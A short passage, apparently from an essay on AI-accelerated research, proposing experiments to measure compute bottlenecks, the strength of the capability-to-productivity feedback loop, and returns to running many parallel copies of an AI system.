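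A company could test whether experiments are a bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

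Another experiment could measure the strength of the loop directly by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others. The difference in their progress would show how much research productivity rises with each point of capability. That figure currently comes from staff estimates of their own productivity.

The same approach would work for λ. A company could set groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a system to work on the same open problem, give each group the same computing power for experiments, and see how much further the larger groups get. Repeating the test with several different models in each group would show how much of the duplicated work comes from the copies being identical.
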